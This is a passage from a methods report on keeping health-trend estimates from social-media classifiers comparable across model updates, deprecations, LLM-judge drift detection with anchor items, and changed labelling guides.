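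Zhang and Yang match the repair to how a new model version changes the scores. If all scores shift together, the team can adjust them. If the ranking of the items changes, the team should score the items again. If the new version no longer separates good items from bad ones, the team should not use it. One version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. About 200 test calls were enough to distinguish the three types of change.

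A fixed test set also goes out of date. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, recommend test data that resemble the new cases a model will be used on. A set from 2019 contains no arguments about COVID-19 boosters, so it can't measure whether a new version handles them better. *RADE* therefore pairs the fixed set with a fresh one at each update.

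### Language models behind an API

A team that stores its own BERT model can run it unchanged for as long as it likes. When a company hosts a language model on its own servers, the company decides how long each version lasts. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one fixed model. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten releases in 19 months. Eight providers published release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) recorded changes in the behaviour of existing versions. A model can also keep its name after a disclosed update. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text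 Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the model version and the prompt.

A recorded version number does not help once the provider has retired the model. Requests to retired Claude models fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the community-run list endoflife.date gives the minimum notice as 60 days. OpenAI's 2026 *Deprecation notice* gave three to six months' notice for a set of older models. Sunkavalli lost access to one model between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. A 60-day overlap yields two monthly figures and cannot cover a flu season, so a team should run the old model on a sample from every past period while the model is still available, and store the outputs.

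Newer versions of a model are not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in any of nine comparisons between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models.

Switching models can change a study's conclusion. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. The estimated share was 27.9% with Zephyr and 43.9% with both Mistral and Qwen. All three mislabelled many opposing tweets as neutral, and none of the four prompts tested fixed this, with the closest estimate reaching 53.9%. Espinosa and Salathé also had to correct models that wrongly labelled vaccine tweets as neutral. On another set of tweets, 43% of which were hate speech, Zephyr's estimate was exactly right because its errors cancelled out, while Mistral's was 75%. A researcher who switched from Zephyr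 to Mistral halfway through a project would have reported a rise from 43% to 75% even if the true share had not changed. These models are far weaker than current ones, and Kotte limits the finding on neutral labels to this one task, so each team has to test how large the bias is in a newer model.

### Deciding whether the system or the judge has drifted

Companies often use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li's method for telling these apart starts with 200 human-labelled items, called anchors. The original judge scores all of them to measure its average gap from the human labels. During monitoring, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every fifth new item.

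A betting process like that of Csillag and colleagues then tests whether the gap has moved. After each anchor, it multiplies its money by

1 + stake × (original average gap − current gap).

A second process bets in the opposite direction. The stake depends only on earlier anchors, so an unchanged judge produces no gain on average. Five quality criteria and two directions give ten processes. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100 times its starting sum.

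A separate monitor raises an alarm when the scores of new items fall. If this is the only alarm, the method reports "system". If the anchor scores trigger an alarm first, or within a set number of items afterwards, it reports "judge", because changes in the product cannot affect the stored anchors. If both the system and the judge have changed, the method still reports "judge", because nobody can trust the scores of new items until the judge has been checked.

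Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300.

| Change | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge replaced by a more lenient model | "judge" in 60 of 60 runs | "judge" in 50 of 60 runs |
| Judge given a stricter prompt, with and without a worse product | "judge" in 110 of 120 runs | "judge" in 120 of 120 runs |
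| Product worse, same judge | "system" in 41 of 60 runs | "system" in 56 of 60 runs |

The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowers scores, and the main monitor reacts only to falls. The anchors also have to detect a judge change quickly. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated judge change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. Repeating an ordinary test after every anchor, which Li calls the industry default, gave false alarms in 75% of chatbot streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting process.

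In a health series, the classifier corresponds to the judge and the stream of posts to the product. The "judge" verdict transfers well, since a silent update or an edited prompt would change the labels on the anchors. The "system" verdict does not transfer well because the method cannot distinguish concept drift from a change in opinion. If new slang lowers a frozen classifier's sensitivity, the measured share of hostile posts falls, but the classifier labels the old anchors exactly as before, so the method would wrongly report a real decline in hostility.

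The human labels cancel out of the test's average because the current gap minus the original gap equals the judge's current score minus its original score. The alarm therefore works without the labels, and they are needed only to tell whether the new judge is better or worse. A health team could simplify the test further by rescoring all its anchors every week. It would also need a monitor that detects both rises and falls, and enough anchors on each topic, since a change limited to one topic is hard to see in a pooled set.

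### When the labelling rules change

An audit corrects a classifier towards the standard that the annotators currently apply. If a new guide tells them to count "I'll wait and see" as hostile, and such posts make up 3% of the stream, an estimated hostile share of 20% jumps to 23%. Prediction-powered inference reproduces this jump with a narrow confidence interval.

Switzerland changed its rules for coding causes of death in 1995. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* estimated the effect by adding a term for the new rules to a model of each trend, which gave a factor for making earlier death rates comparable with later ones. Researchers with stored posts can measure the effect of a new labelling guide directly by relabelling their old audit samples under it. Relabelling eight quarterly samples of 500 posts, with three crowd workers per post, would cost $480 at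 the $0.04 per label that Espinosa and Salathé paid, and expert labels would cost much more.

When the annotators change, the old and new teams also need to label some of the same posts under the same guide. This matters more for some tasks than others. On four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the average grades of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the language models spread over 15% to 33%. By contrast, *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) found that experts who judged whether scientific terms had changed in meaning agreed with each other no more than with language models. Stance towards vaccines is also hard to judge, as Müller and Salathé's annotators showed. For a trend, the teams should compare the share of posts each puts in the class as well as their agreement, since annotators can disagree on many posts and still arrive at the same share.

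### Publishing the revised series

Every published figure needs a version number that identifies the model, the prompt or training data, the labelling guide and the keyword list. *OLAF* (2025) reports that studies using language models as annotators sometimes omit the prompt and the model version. When a team revises its series, it should keep the old one available, show both for the period where they overlap and give the date of each change, so that readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the version.

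Revision also affects users, because alert thresholds have to change with the version. If a health department has set an alert at 22% hostile posts, the old version in the example would never trigger it, while the new one would trigger it throughout the third year. If there are no labels or overlap to connect two versions, it is safest to publish two separate series. Researchers studying obesity among working adults took this approach with the National Health Interview Survey, analysing 1986–1995 and 1997–2002 separately.
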